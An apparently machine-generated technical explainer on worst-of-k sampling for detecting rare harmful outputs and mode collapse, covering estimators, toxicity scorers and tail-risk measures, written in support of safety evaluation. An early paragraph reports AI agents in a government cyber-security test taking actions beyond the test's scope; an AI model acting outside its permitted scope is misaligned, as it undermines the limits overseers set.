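# Worst-of-k sampling as a test for rare toxic outputs and mode collapse in language models

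## Why an average score hides rare outputs

Worst-of-k sampling tests a language model for harmful output. A tester gives the model the same prompt k times, has a scorer (a classifier or a second model) rate each answer from 0 for harmless to 1 for severe, and keeps the highest rating. Testers repeat the prompt because language models usually draw their answers partly at random, so the same question can produce twenty-four polite replies and one vile one. The number of different answers and the spread of their scores also help show whether the model has narrowed to a few stock replies, which researchers call mode collapse.

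Repetition matters in the same way for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber-security challenge 122 times, spread over seven models. In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took actions outside the scope of the test, for a total of 19 such actions. The overall rate of about 8% is an average over very different models. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a count that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. One was among the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and there were none in the 44 runs with the other five models. A single Mythos 5 run picked at random would have had a roughly four in five chance of showing nothing wrong. The runs were not independent draws from one fixed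 probability, because they differed in set-up and some agents came across material that earlier ones had left online.

### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token i is exp(uᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(uⱼ) over all tokens j, where uᵢ is the logit of token i. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* calculates these probabilities for the opening "So long and thanks for", using a vocabulary of only four words. The table gives the chapter's figures and adds a last column that applies the top-p rule to them.

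| Next word | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 1 with top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here "all", so the same model returns the same text every time it gets the same prompt. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so at temperature 1 it picks "all" 44% of the time and "that" 8% of the time. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and computes new probabilities for the next one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so an answer can be rare even if every word in it is ordinary. For example, a text made of ten tokens that each had a probability of one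 half appears on average once in 1,024 attempts.

Sampling divides every logit by the temperature before softmax. Temperatures below 1 widen the gaps between logits and bring sampling closer to greedy decoding, while temperatures above 1 narrow them. At temperature 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They had found that methods which always seek the most likely text produce bland or looping output, while the low-probability tail of the distribution is unreliable. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) gives the exact rule, which is to keep the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to more than p, give every other token probability zero, and rescale the remaining probabilities.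 With p at 0.9, "that" is dropped because the probabilities of "all", "the" and "your" already sum to 0.92.

Temperature and top-p both affect which rare outputs a test can find. Suppose a toxic sentence could begin only with "that". In 25 draws, the word would have an 88% chance of appearing at least once at temperature 1 and about a 40% chance at temperature 0.5. Under top-p 0.9, it would never appear, however many draws the tester made.

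Greedy decoding can hide even more. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, taking one greedy answer per request and then 10,000 samples at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful greedy answer to 1.6% of the requests, but 74.0% drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so two models with the same greedy score differed by about 10 percentage points under repeated sampling. Some of the rise may come from errors by the judge. With a false-positive rate of one in 10,000, a judge would flag at least one of the 10,000 samples for most requests, even if every answer were harmless.

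Taking several samples is better than taking one, but how much better depends on how rare the failure is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which studied how refusals change between random samples, found that classifying prompts from a single answer gets 7.6% of them wrong. It recommends at least three samples per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. That advice suits prompts on which a model's behavior changes often. If a failure has a 2% chance of appearing in each sample, ten samples will miss it 82% of the time.

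### What a toxicity scorer returns

Sampling on this scale produces far more text than people can read, so software rates it. For years the usual choice was Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) used it to build a test from 100,000 sentence openings from web text. Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Its classifier was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and returns a number between 0 and 1.

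Gehman and colleagues read that number as a probability because of how the service calibrates its scores, so about 70% of texts scoring 0.7 should be toxic. The score therefore measures the classifier's confidence and only loosely reflects how vicious the text is. For example, a plain swearword can score higher than a veiled threat. Gehman and colleagues count an output as toxic if it scores 0.5 or more. Other scorers return coarser values. Angell and colleagues used a judge with five grades, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted 0.75 or more as harmful.

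Automatic scorers make mistakes. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 outputs themselves and agreed with the scorer Perspective on 80% of them. The Allen Institute for AI's project page, *Real Toxicity Prompts*, warns that automatic scoring often misses subtle offence and flags harmless text about minorities. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active only until December 31, 2026. After that, testers will be unable to score new models with the tool that produced many older results.

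Toxicity scores tend to cluster near zero, with a small number much higher. In *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026) took one GPT-2 continuation for each of a set of RealToxicityPrompts openings and found that 4.2% scored above 0.5. Gehman and colleagues had drawn 25 continuations per opening from the same small version of GPT-2, also with top-p at 0.9 and a limit of 20 tokens. Among non-toxic openings, 48% produced at least one toxic continuation. The two studies used different selections of prompts, so the comparison is rough, but much the same model can plainly produce toxic text in about 4% of single outputs and at least once in 25 samples for 48% of prompts.

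### Four models with the same mean

A hypothetical example shows what information the mean loses. Four models each have a mean toxicity of 0.02 over a large set of prompts, and we assume for now that the score accurately measures severity.

- Model A writes varied text, and every output scores 0.02.
- Model B scores 1 on 2% of its outputs and 0 on the others, with the same odds on every prompt.
- Model C always scores 1 on 2% of the prompts and always 0 on the rest.
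- Model D has one fixed text for each prompt, and every text scores 0.02.

The table shows what a tester would find with k = 25. Within-prompt standard deviation is the spread of scores among outputs for the same prompt, and between-prompt standard deviation is the spread of the prompts' average scores.

| Model | Mean | Worst-of-25, averaged over prompts | Within-prompt standard deviation | Between-prompt standard deviation | Distinct texts per prompt |
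|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0 | 25 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.14 | 25 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

B's 0.40 is the chance that at least one of 25 outputs is a severe one, 1 − 0.98²⁵. The 0.14 is the square root of 0.02 × 0.98, and it belongs to B and C alike: both mix zeros and ones in the same proportion, B inside each prompt and C across prompts. (These are the models' true values. With 25 samples per prompt, B's prompt averages would scatter by about 0.03 through luck alone, so a real test would not show a clean zero.)

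A, B, C and D all have the same mean. Only B differs from the others in worst-of-25 score and within-prompt standard deviation. Only C differs in between-prompt standard deviation, and only D in the number of distinct texts. To tell all four apart, a tester needs the between-prompt standard deviation, the number of distinct texts, and either the worst-of-25 score or the within-prompt standard deviation.

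C's worst-of-25 is as low as A's, even though C gives a severe answer every time someone types one of its bad prompts. C's score on a given prompt never changes, so one answer per prompt is enough to find every bad prompt in the test set, and the developer can then work on those prompts. B has no such set of prompts to fix, but if a tester takes only one answer per prompt, B and C look the same, with about 2% of prompts failing in each case. D's single fixed text is fine if the prompt asks for a capital city, but it is a serious fault if the prompt asks for a poem.

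Real models rarely fit one of these types, but measurements show that their average scores also hide rare outputs. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sampled answers to 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, first 5 times per prompt and then 150 times in a separate run. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe answers rose only from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63% while the number of such prompts rose from 84 to 290. The automatic judge matched a human rater on only 80% of 200 sampled answers, so some of the added prompts are probably false alarms. Even so, Qwen looks like a blend of B and C, because almost three quarters of the prompts gave no unsafe answer in 150 tries, while hundreds of others failed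 too rarely for five tries to catch.

A real parallel to model D is harder to document. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey of agents in production, whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while the diversity of their outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. This evidence is second-hand and concerns accuracy, whereas the invented model D concerns toxicity, but in both cases the average stays steady while the range of answers narrows.

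### When the average is the right measure

The average is the right statistic when harms add up and no single output is decisive. Total expected harm is then the number of outputs multiplied by the mean, however the harm is distributed. At a million outputs a day, with prompts in the same proportions as in the test, each of the four invented models has an expected total harm of 20,000. If the harm is a curt reply that takes a support worker a minute to smooth over, the operator can budget from the mean and ignore the rest of the table.

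The average also takes few samples to estimate. Broadwater and Broadwater got nearly the same rate from five samples per prompt as from 150. The average does not depend on k, whereas a worst-of-k figure can only stay level or rise as k grows, so two worst-of-k figures are comparable only at the same k.

Estimating total harm requires prompts that resemble real use, which most safety benchmarks do not provide. Gehman and colleagues chose 25,000 sentences from each of four toxicity ranges because toxic text is fairly rare online. Multiplying the average score on such a set by a day's traffic would give a meaningless number unless the tester first reweighted the prompts to match what users type.

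The average is the wrong measure when a single output, such as a working recipe for a poison, can do damage that thousands of good ones do not offset. Model A's million faintly unpleasant sentences and model B's 20,000 severe ones have the same total score, but hardly anyone would consider them equivalent. The relevant measure in such cases is the probability of at least one severe output. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The expected count is one a day, and they write as though that were also the probability of at least one harmful answer, but the two are close only when the expected count is far below one. Here the probability is about 63%. With ten million queries, the expected count rises from one to ten, while the probability rises only from 63% to more than 99.99%.

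## The worst of k samples, and how to estimate it

A prompt's harm rate, written p, is the probability that one sampled output for it passes the harm threshold. If a tester draws k outputs independently, all of them stay below the threshold with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one passes it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

If 2% of the outputs for a prompt are harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful output is about 10% with 5 samples, 18% with 10, 40% with 25 and 87% with 100.

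Testers summarise results across many prompts in two ways. The at-least-one rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of the k outputs passes the threshold. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among the k outputs, averaged over the prompts. The two can disagree about whether models differ. If one model's worst output scores 0.55 on every prompt and another's scores 0.95, both have an at-least-one rate of 1 at a threshold of 0.5, but their expected maximum toxicity is 0.55 and 0.95 respectively.

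The at-least-one rate is easy to misread because it counts prompts, not outputs. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a toxicity test in 17 languages, describes it as showing how frequently a model generates toxicity. But if every prompt had the same harm rate, a harm rate of only 2.6% would produce an at-least-one rate of 0.48 at k = 25. If harm rates vary between prompts, the average harm rate needed to produce the same 0.48 is higher.

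For the same reason, the average harm rate alone doesn't determine the at-least-one rate. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) makes the equivalent point about programming tests. For a single problem, the success rate in one try determines the success rate in k tries, so there is no point in reporting both. But the overall success rate on a set of problems averages a different curve for each problem, so two models with the same rate at k = 1 can have different rates as k grows.

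### RealToxicityPrompts

RealToxicityPrompts introduced both measures to toxicity testing in 2020. Gehman and colleagues split each of their 100,000 web sentences in half and used the first half as the prompt. Perspective rated about 22,000 of these prompts as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic. The team then drew 25 continuations per prompt from each of five models. Three were successive GPT models from OpenAI. The other two were both CTRL, a model that takes a code for the kind of text wanted, run once with the code for web text and once with the code for Wikipedia.

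| Model | Expected maximum, toxic prompts | Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | At-least-one rate, toxic prompts | At-least-one rate, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (web) | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| CTRL (Wikipedia) | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.44 |

GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the GPT-2 model in this test, but their results were almost the same. Gehman and colleagues attribute the similarity to training data, since OpenAI designed GPT-3's data to resemble GPT-2's.

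On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2's expected maximum is 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.22 across prompts. Because the average worst output scores so close to the 0.5 threshold, a slightly different threshold could change the at-least-one rate a good deal. It would not change the expected maximum, which does not use a threshold.

The team also ran the models with only the start-of-text marker as a prompt. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. For most of the five models, it passed 0.9 within 1,000 outputs.

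### Where the worst score falls

If scores are continuous, so that ties do not occur, the worst of k samples falls on average at quantile k/(k + 1) of the prompt's score distribution. To see why, suppose we draw k + 1 outputs for one prompt. Each is equally likely to have the highest score, so the last one scores higher than all the others with probability 1/(k + 1). This means that, on average, a share 1/(k + 1) of the model's possible outputs would score above the worst of the first k.

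On average, the worst of 25 samples falls at the 25/26 quantile, or about the 96th percentile. The worst of 5 falls at the 83rd percentile, the worst of 10 at the 91st, and the worst of 100 at the 99th. These positions do not depend on the shape of the distribution, so they are useful for choosing k. Twenty-five samples will usually miss the worst one in a thousand outputs for a prompt.

The worst output in a single set of samples can fall some way from its average percentile. With k = 25, it falls between about the 89th and 99.8th percentiles 90% of the time. The worst-of-25 score for a single prompt is therefore noisy, but averaging over many prompts reduces this noise in the final figure.

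### Estimating from more than k samples

A tester who draws exactly k outputs per prompt can report the highest score. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repeated tests equals the true value. If the tester has n > k outputs, a better estimate uses all of them.

Start with the at-least-one rate. Write C(n, k) for the number of different sets of k outputs that one can pick from n. If c of the n outputs are harmful, C(n − c, k) of those sets contain no harmful output. The share of sets with at least one is

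1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives this formula for programming tests, where c is the number of correct programs. If 2 of 100 outputs are harmful and k = 25, a random set of 25 misses the first harmful output with probability 75/100 and then the second with probability 74/99. It therefore misses both with probability 0.56, and the estimate is 0.44. If fewer than k outputs are harmless, every set includes a harmful one and the estimate is 1. The tester computes the estimate for each prompt and averages the results.

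The expected maximum works the same way, with the highest score in each set in place of a yes or no. Nobody has to list the sets, because sorting the scores from lowest to highest, g₁ to gₙ, shows how often each one comes out on top. Score gᵢ is the highest in a set only if the other k − 1 members come from the i − 1 scores below it, which can happen in C(i − 1, k − 1) ways. The estimate is therefore a weighted sum:

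[C(k − 1, k − 1) gₖ + C(k, k − 1) gₖ₊₁ + … + C(n − 1, k − 1) gₙ] / C(n, k)

The sum starts at gₖ because none of the k − 1 lowest scores can be the maximum of a set of k outputs. With four scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and k = 2, there are six pairs. The 0.2 is the higher score in one pair, the 0.3 in two and the 0.9 in three, so the estimate is (0.2 + 0.6 + 2.7)/6, or about 0.58.

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this sum is unbiased and rearranges it to avoid computing the full binomial coefficients, which can be very large. For example, C(100, 25) is about 2.4 × 10²³.

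*OrderGrad* (2026) proves a more general result for the score at any rank among k outputs. A random set of k outputs from n independent draws has the same distribution as k fresh draws, so averaging that score over all such sets gives an unbiased estimate of its expected value. A tester could use this to estimate, say, the second-worst score of 25, which is less sensitive to a single scoring mistake.

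These formulas hold only if the n outputs are independent draws for the same prompt. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises running one program through n test cases and treating those as n attempts. A toxicity tester would make the same mistake by cutting one long answer into 25 passages and counting each as a sample. The passages are not independent, because a model that has just written one insult is more likely to write another.

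The number of samples, n, must also be reasonably large compared with k for the estimate to be stable. At n = k, the estimated at-least-one rate for a single prompt can only be 0 or 1.

### Why resampling with replacement gives too low a maximum

The bootstrap is a common shortcut. The tester draws k outputs at random from the n, with replacement, records the highest score, and averages these maximums over many rounds. The same output can appear more than once in a round, and a repeat cannot raise the maximum, so the average comes out too low.

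Sampling with replacement from the four scores above gives 16 ordered pairs, 4 of which pair an output with itself. The average maximum over the 16 is 0.53, compared with 0.58 over the six pairs of distinct outputs.

The gap is widest when n is no larger than k. If a tester draws 25 outputs with replacement from a pool of 25, each round contains about 16 different outputs on average and misses the highest-scoring one 36% of the time.

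Plugging an observed harm rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k has the same flaw, because the formula then describes k draws with replacement from the n outputs. Suppose the true harm rate is 2%, so the true worst-of-25 probability is 0.40. A tester who draws 25 outputs per prompt, puts each prompt's observed harm rate into the formula and averages the results will get about 0.28. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, some shortfall remains even when n is more than five times k.

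The bias hardly matters when the pool is big enough. Gehman and colleagues used the bootstrap for their unprompted results, but they drew from 10,000 outputs per model, so a round of 100 contains less than one repeat on average. But their curves extend to rounds of 10,000, and a round of that size misses the pool's highest-scoring output 37% of the time.

There is still a serious argument for the biased method. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, studied the best accuracy a researcher should expect from a given number of training runs. In a simulation with pools of 30 scores, the with-replacement estimate was too low on average, but it varied less than the unbiased one and had a smaller mean squared error.

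Dodge and colleagues then ran two text classifiers 100 times each to establish which was better, and checked how often smaller samples of 15 to 30 runs gave the wrong answer. The unbiased estimate gave the wrong answer more often than the with-replacement estimate, so they recommend the latter.

Their advice suits a comparison between two single pools, where noise is the main problem. A toxicity test has a separate pool for every prompt and averages over thousands of prompts, which removes most of the noise but not the bias. With GPT-2's standard deviation of 0.22 and about 77,000 non-toxic prompts, the standard error of the expected maximum is less than 0.001. The unbiased estimate is therefore the better choice here.

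### Other measures of the tail

Worst-of-k is one of several ways to summarise the severe end of a distribution. *QuEst* (Deng, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) expresses a family of such measures as weighted averages of the scores' quantiles.

- The mean gives every quantile the same weight.
- A fixed quantile, such as the 96th percentile, puts all the weight on one point.
- Tail value-at-risk, a term from finance, spreads the weight evenly over a chosen share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth.

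They do not list worst-of-k, but it fits the same form. It gives quantile q a weight of k·q^(k−1), which rises steeply as q approaches 1. For k = 25, the worst tenth of outputs gets 93% of the weight, and most of that goes to the worst outputs within that tenth.

The measures change differently as harm becomes more common. Model B is one of the invented models in the previous section. For every prompt, 2% of its outputs score 1 and the rest score 0. The table shows each measure for B and for versions of it with other harm rates.

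| Measure | Harm rate 1% | Harm rate 2% | Harm rate 5% | Harm rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 96th percentile | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Worst-of-25 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.996 |
| Probability that all 25 are safe | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.004 |

The 96th percentile stays at 0 until the harm rate passes 4%, then jumps to 1. The worst of 25 samples falls at the 96th percentile on average, but its expected score can be far from the score at that percentile. The mean of the worst tenth rises linearly until the harm rate reaches 10%, then stays flat. The expected worst-of-25 score keeps rising but is almost at its maximum by a harm rate of 20%, so it is a poor way to compare two very harmful models.

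Tail value-at-risk has the practical advantage that its definition does not involve k, so a tester who takes 5 samples per prompt and one who takes 50 are estimating the same quantity. It is difficult to apply prompt by prompt, because the worst tenth of 10 outputs is a single output.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by pooling outputs across prompts. They drew 10 continuations from each of five open models for each of about 20,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings, giving roughly 200,000 per model, and combined six Perspective scores into one. They also avoided choosing a tail share by counting one model as clearly better than another only if its tail average is at least as good at every share, from the very worst outputs to the whole distribution. A statistical test then ranks the models by how far they fall short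 of this standard.

Of the five models, MosaicML's MPT 30B ranked least toxic by tail average and the largest Llama 2 model ranked most toxic. Ranking by quantiles gave the same order on the full set of prompts. The order changed when Perspective rated the prompt and continuation together instead of the continuation alone, with Falcon 40B moving from fourth place to second.

Pooling discards the information about which prompt each output came from. In the invented model C, all severe answers come from 2% of prompts. Its pooled worst tenth averages 0.20, the same as B's, but its worst-of-25 is 0.02, while B's is 0.40. To find out whether a user can get a severe answer by repeating an ordinary question, a tester has to keep the prompts separate.

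A tail average also needs many scored outputs, since it discards most of them. Deng and colleagues tried to cut the cost by combining a few scores from an expensive judge with 2,000 from a cheap one. They used the outputs scored by both judges to correct the cheap judge's bias. They estimated the average toxicity of the worst quarter of responses for each of eight chatbots. The combined method ranked the chatbots more accurately than the expensive scores alone.

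### When k samples mean success

The same formulas are used in tests of ability. In programming tests, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so it is mathematically the same as the at-least-one rate, except that a high value is good rather than bad.

In tests of correctness, the worst of k answers is correct only if all k are. If a model solves a problem with probability p, this happens with probability p^k. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of getting at least one of five attempts right (pass@5) and a 33% chance of getting all five right. If c of n attempts are correct, C(c, k)/C(n, k) is an unbiased estimate of p^k.

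Safety researchers sometimes report the share of prompts on which all k answers are safe, which is 1 minus the at-least-one rate. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported it for twelve reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They sampled five responses to each of 60 requests that break safety policies. For DeepSeek-R1, 93.7% of individual responses were safe. At least three of the five responses were safe on 98.3% of the requests, but all five were safe on only 78.3%. The at-least-one rate was therefore 21.7%, more than three times the 6.3% rate of unsafe individual responses.

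Google's Gemini-Thinking gave safe single responses 88.0% of the time, almost six percentage points below DeepSeek-R1. All five of its responses were safe on 76.7% of the requests, and on this measure the two models differ by the equivalent of only one request in 60. DeepSeek-R1 is clearly safer when judged on single answers, but the test shows almost no difference for a user who keeps asking.

### Comparing results at different k

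Some later toxicity tests used fewer than 25 samples per prompt. HELM, Stanford University's broad benchmark for language models, takes 5, and Jain and colleagues took 10. A model with a harm rate of 2% on every prompt would have an at-least-one rate of 0.10 in a 5-sample test and 0.40 in a 25-sample one. Comparing those figures directly could make the model seem four times as toxic in the second test, even though its harm rate is the same.

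Jain and colleagues tested 62 models and reported mainly average toxicity, because they saw similar trends in all their measures. But among six multilingual models tested in languages with plentiful training data, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the highest average toxicity (0.197) and the lowest at-least-one rate (0.264), meaning the smallest share of prompts that produced any toxic output. Two measures can therefore show similar trends across many models and still rank a particular pair of models differently.

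A single table can also mix different values of k. Gehman and colleagues tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic, including PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state while it writes. PPLM took 14 seconds per output, compared with 0.2 for plain GPT-2, so they ran it on only 10,000 prompts and took 10 samples for each. They took 25 samples per prompt for every other method, and the caption of the results table gives 25 for every row, including PPLM's.

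On non-toxic prompts, the at-least-one rate was 0.17 for PPLM and 0.23 for further pretraining. These rates are not directly comparable because PPLM was sampled fewer times per prompt, so it had fewer chances to produce a toxic output. The published average is enough to bound PPLM's rate at 25 samples, but not to calculate it exactly.

Let q be the probability that a given prompt produces at least one toxic output in 10 samples. Then 1 − q is (1 − p)^10. Raising it to the power 2.5 gives (1 − p)^25, so the probability of at least one toxic output in 25 samples is

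f(q) = 1 − (1 − q)^2.5

The slope of this function is 2.5(1 − q)^1.5, which falls as q rises, so the curve bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(q) over the prompts is therefore at most f of the average q. The average q is 0.17, and f(0.17) is 1 − 0.83^2.5, or 0.37. PPLM would reach this upper limit if every prompt had the same harm rate, about 1.8%.

The lower limit is 0.17, since extra samples cannot remove a toxic output that has already appeared. PPLM's rate would stay at 0.17 if 17% of prompts always gave a toxic output and the rest never did. Its rate at k = 25 therefore lies between 0.17 and 0.37, apart from sampling error, and 0.23 is within that range.

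The same inequality holds for the expected maximum. A score between 0 and 1 equals the fraction of thresholds between 0 and 1 that it exceeds, so the expected maximum is the at-least-one rate averaged over all thresholds and prompts. The table shows the limits for both measures.

| Measure | PPLM, k = 10 | PPLM, possible range at k = 25 | Further pretraining, k = 25 | Plain GPT-2, k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
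| At-least-one rate, non-toxic prompts | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| At-least-one rate, toxic prompts | 0.49 | 0.49 to 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Expected maximum, non-toxic prompts | 0.32 | 0.32 to 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Expected maximum, toxic prompts | 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.84 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

In all four rows, the figure for further pretraining falls within PPLM's possible range, so the published results do not establish which method is better. The evidence that PPLM improves on plain GPT-2 is stronger, because even PPLM's highest possible at-least-one rates, 0.37 and 0.81, are below GPT-2's 0.48 and 0.88. The ranges for the expected maximum are too wide to confirm the improvement by that measure.

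With no prompt, there is only one harm rate, so the conversion is exact. PPLM's unprompted at-least-one rate was 0.05. If that rate also came from 10 samples, the rate at 25 would be 0.12, which is worse than the 0.09 for further pretraining. However, the team's unprompted tests drew on larger pools of outputs, so the 0.05 may already be the rate at 25 samples.

Two other differences complicate the comparison. PPLM ran on GPT-2 medium and the other methods on GPT-2 small, though without steering the two models differed little on non-toxic prompts. PPLM also sampled only from the ten most likely tokens at each step, while the other methods used top-p 0.9. Cutting off less likely tokens could have removed some toxic outputs whether or not the steering worked.

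The mismatch in k, at least, can be corrected without new sampling, because the further-pretrained model already has 25 scored outputs per prompt. The formulas above, with n = 25 and k = 10, give its results at PPLM's k. By the same inequality, its at-least-one rate on non-toxic prompts would then be between 0.10 and 0.23. Calculating the exact rate on the same 10,000 prompts that PPLM received would settle that part of the comparison.

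## Rare on every prompt, or frequent on a few

PPLM's possible range at 25 samples was so wide because its published average does not show how the toxic outputs are distributed across prompts. Any single harm rate has this limitation. If 2% of a model's outputs are harmful, it may have a 2% risk on every prompt, like the invented model B, or it may always produce harmful outputs on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, like model C. Most real models lie somewhere between, and measuring the at-least-one rate at several values of k shows roughly where.

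The table gives the at-least-one rate for four ways of spreading an average harm rate of 2% across prompts. The middle two use the beta distribution, which describes quantities between 0 and 1. Its parameters are α and β, and its mean is α/(α + β).

| Harm rates over the prompts | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 25 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% on every prompt | 0.020 | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.397 | 0.867 | 1.000 |
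| Beta(0.2, 9.8) | 0.020 | 0.082 | 0.135 | 0.228 | 0.388 | 0.607 |
| Beta(0.02, 0.98) | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.074 | 0.099 | 0.139 |
| 100% on 2% of prompts | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

If harm rates across prompts follow a Beta(0.02, 0.98) distribution, about 83% of prompts have a harm rate below one in 10,000, while 1.4% fail more than half the time. Most of the bad prompts show up in the first few samples, so going from 25 samples per prompt to 100 raises the share of prompts with at least one harmful output only from 0.074 to 0.099. If every prompt had the same 2% harm rate, the same increase in samples would raise that share from 0.40 to 0.87.

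### Why equal risk gives the highest curve

If two prompts each have a harm rate of 2%, each has a 0.40 chance of producing at least one harmful output in 25 samples. If the rates are instead 0% and 4%, the mean rate is still 2%, but the chances become 0 and 0.64, which average 0.32. The average is lower because a second harmful output from the same prompt does not count.

The general argument uses the shape of f(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^k. Its second derivative is −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2), which is negative whenever k is above 1 and p is below 1, so the curve bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of f(p) over the prompts is then at most f(m), where m is the mean harm rate:

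at-least-one rate ≤ 1 − (1 − m)^k

For k above 1, the two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same harm rate. The worst-of-k rate also cannot be lower than m, and it equals m only if each prompt always fails or never fails.

Surana and colleagues found that 4.2% of single GPT-2 outputs were toxic. From that mean alone, these limits put the at-least-one rate at k = 25 anywhere from 0.04 to 0.66. Gehman and colleagues measured 0.48, which is well into the upper part of that range. If the two selections of prompts are similar, GPT-2's toxicity comes from many prompts that each produce toxic text occasionally.

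Two samples per prompt are enough to start measuring how harm rates vary across prompts. At k = 2, f(p) is 2p − p², and the at-least-one rate is below the equal-risk limit by exactly the variance of p over the prompts. For model C, the limit is 0.0396 and the rate is 0.02, so the variance is 0.0196 and the between-prompt standard deviation is 0.14. The rate at k = 3 also depends on the average of p³, the rate at k = 4 on the average of p⁴, and so on. Each additional k therefore gives new information about the distribution of harm rates, and two models with the same mean and variance can still have different rates at k = 100.

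A curve that flattens early therefore points to a limited set of bad prompts that a developer can fix, as with model C, while one that stays close to the equal-risk limit points to a model like B.

### The beta-binomial model

Testers never see harm rates directly. They see counts, and a count of zero in 25 samples is compatible with a harm rate of zero, of 0.1% or even of 5%. The beta-binomial model deals with this in two steps. It treats each prompt's harm rate as a random draw from a beta distribution, and the number of harmful outputs as a binomial draw with that rate. The probability of s harmful outputs in n samples is then

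C(n, s) · B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard integral. The tester computes this probability for every prompt's count and picks the α and β that make the whole set of counts most likely. This works better than fitting a curve to the observed rates s/n, which treats each rate as exact even when it comes from only a few samples.

Once the tester has α and β, the whole curve follows. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, give the expected share of prompts with no harmful output in k samples. It is equal to a product of k fractions:

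β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For Beta(0.02, 0.98) and k = 2, this is 0.98/1 × 1.98/2 = 0.9702, so the at-least-one rate is 0.0298.

Each fraction is the chance that the next output is harmless, given that all the earlier ones were. Under Beta(0.02, 0.98), the first output for a prompt has a 2% chance of being harmful. After 25 harmless outputs, the 26th has a 0.08% chance, because the prompt is probably one of the safe ones. If every prompt had a 2% harm rate, the 26th output would still have a 2% chance of being harmful.

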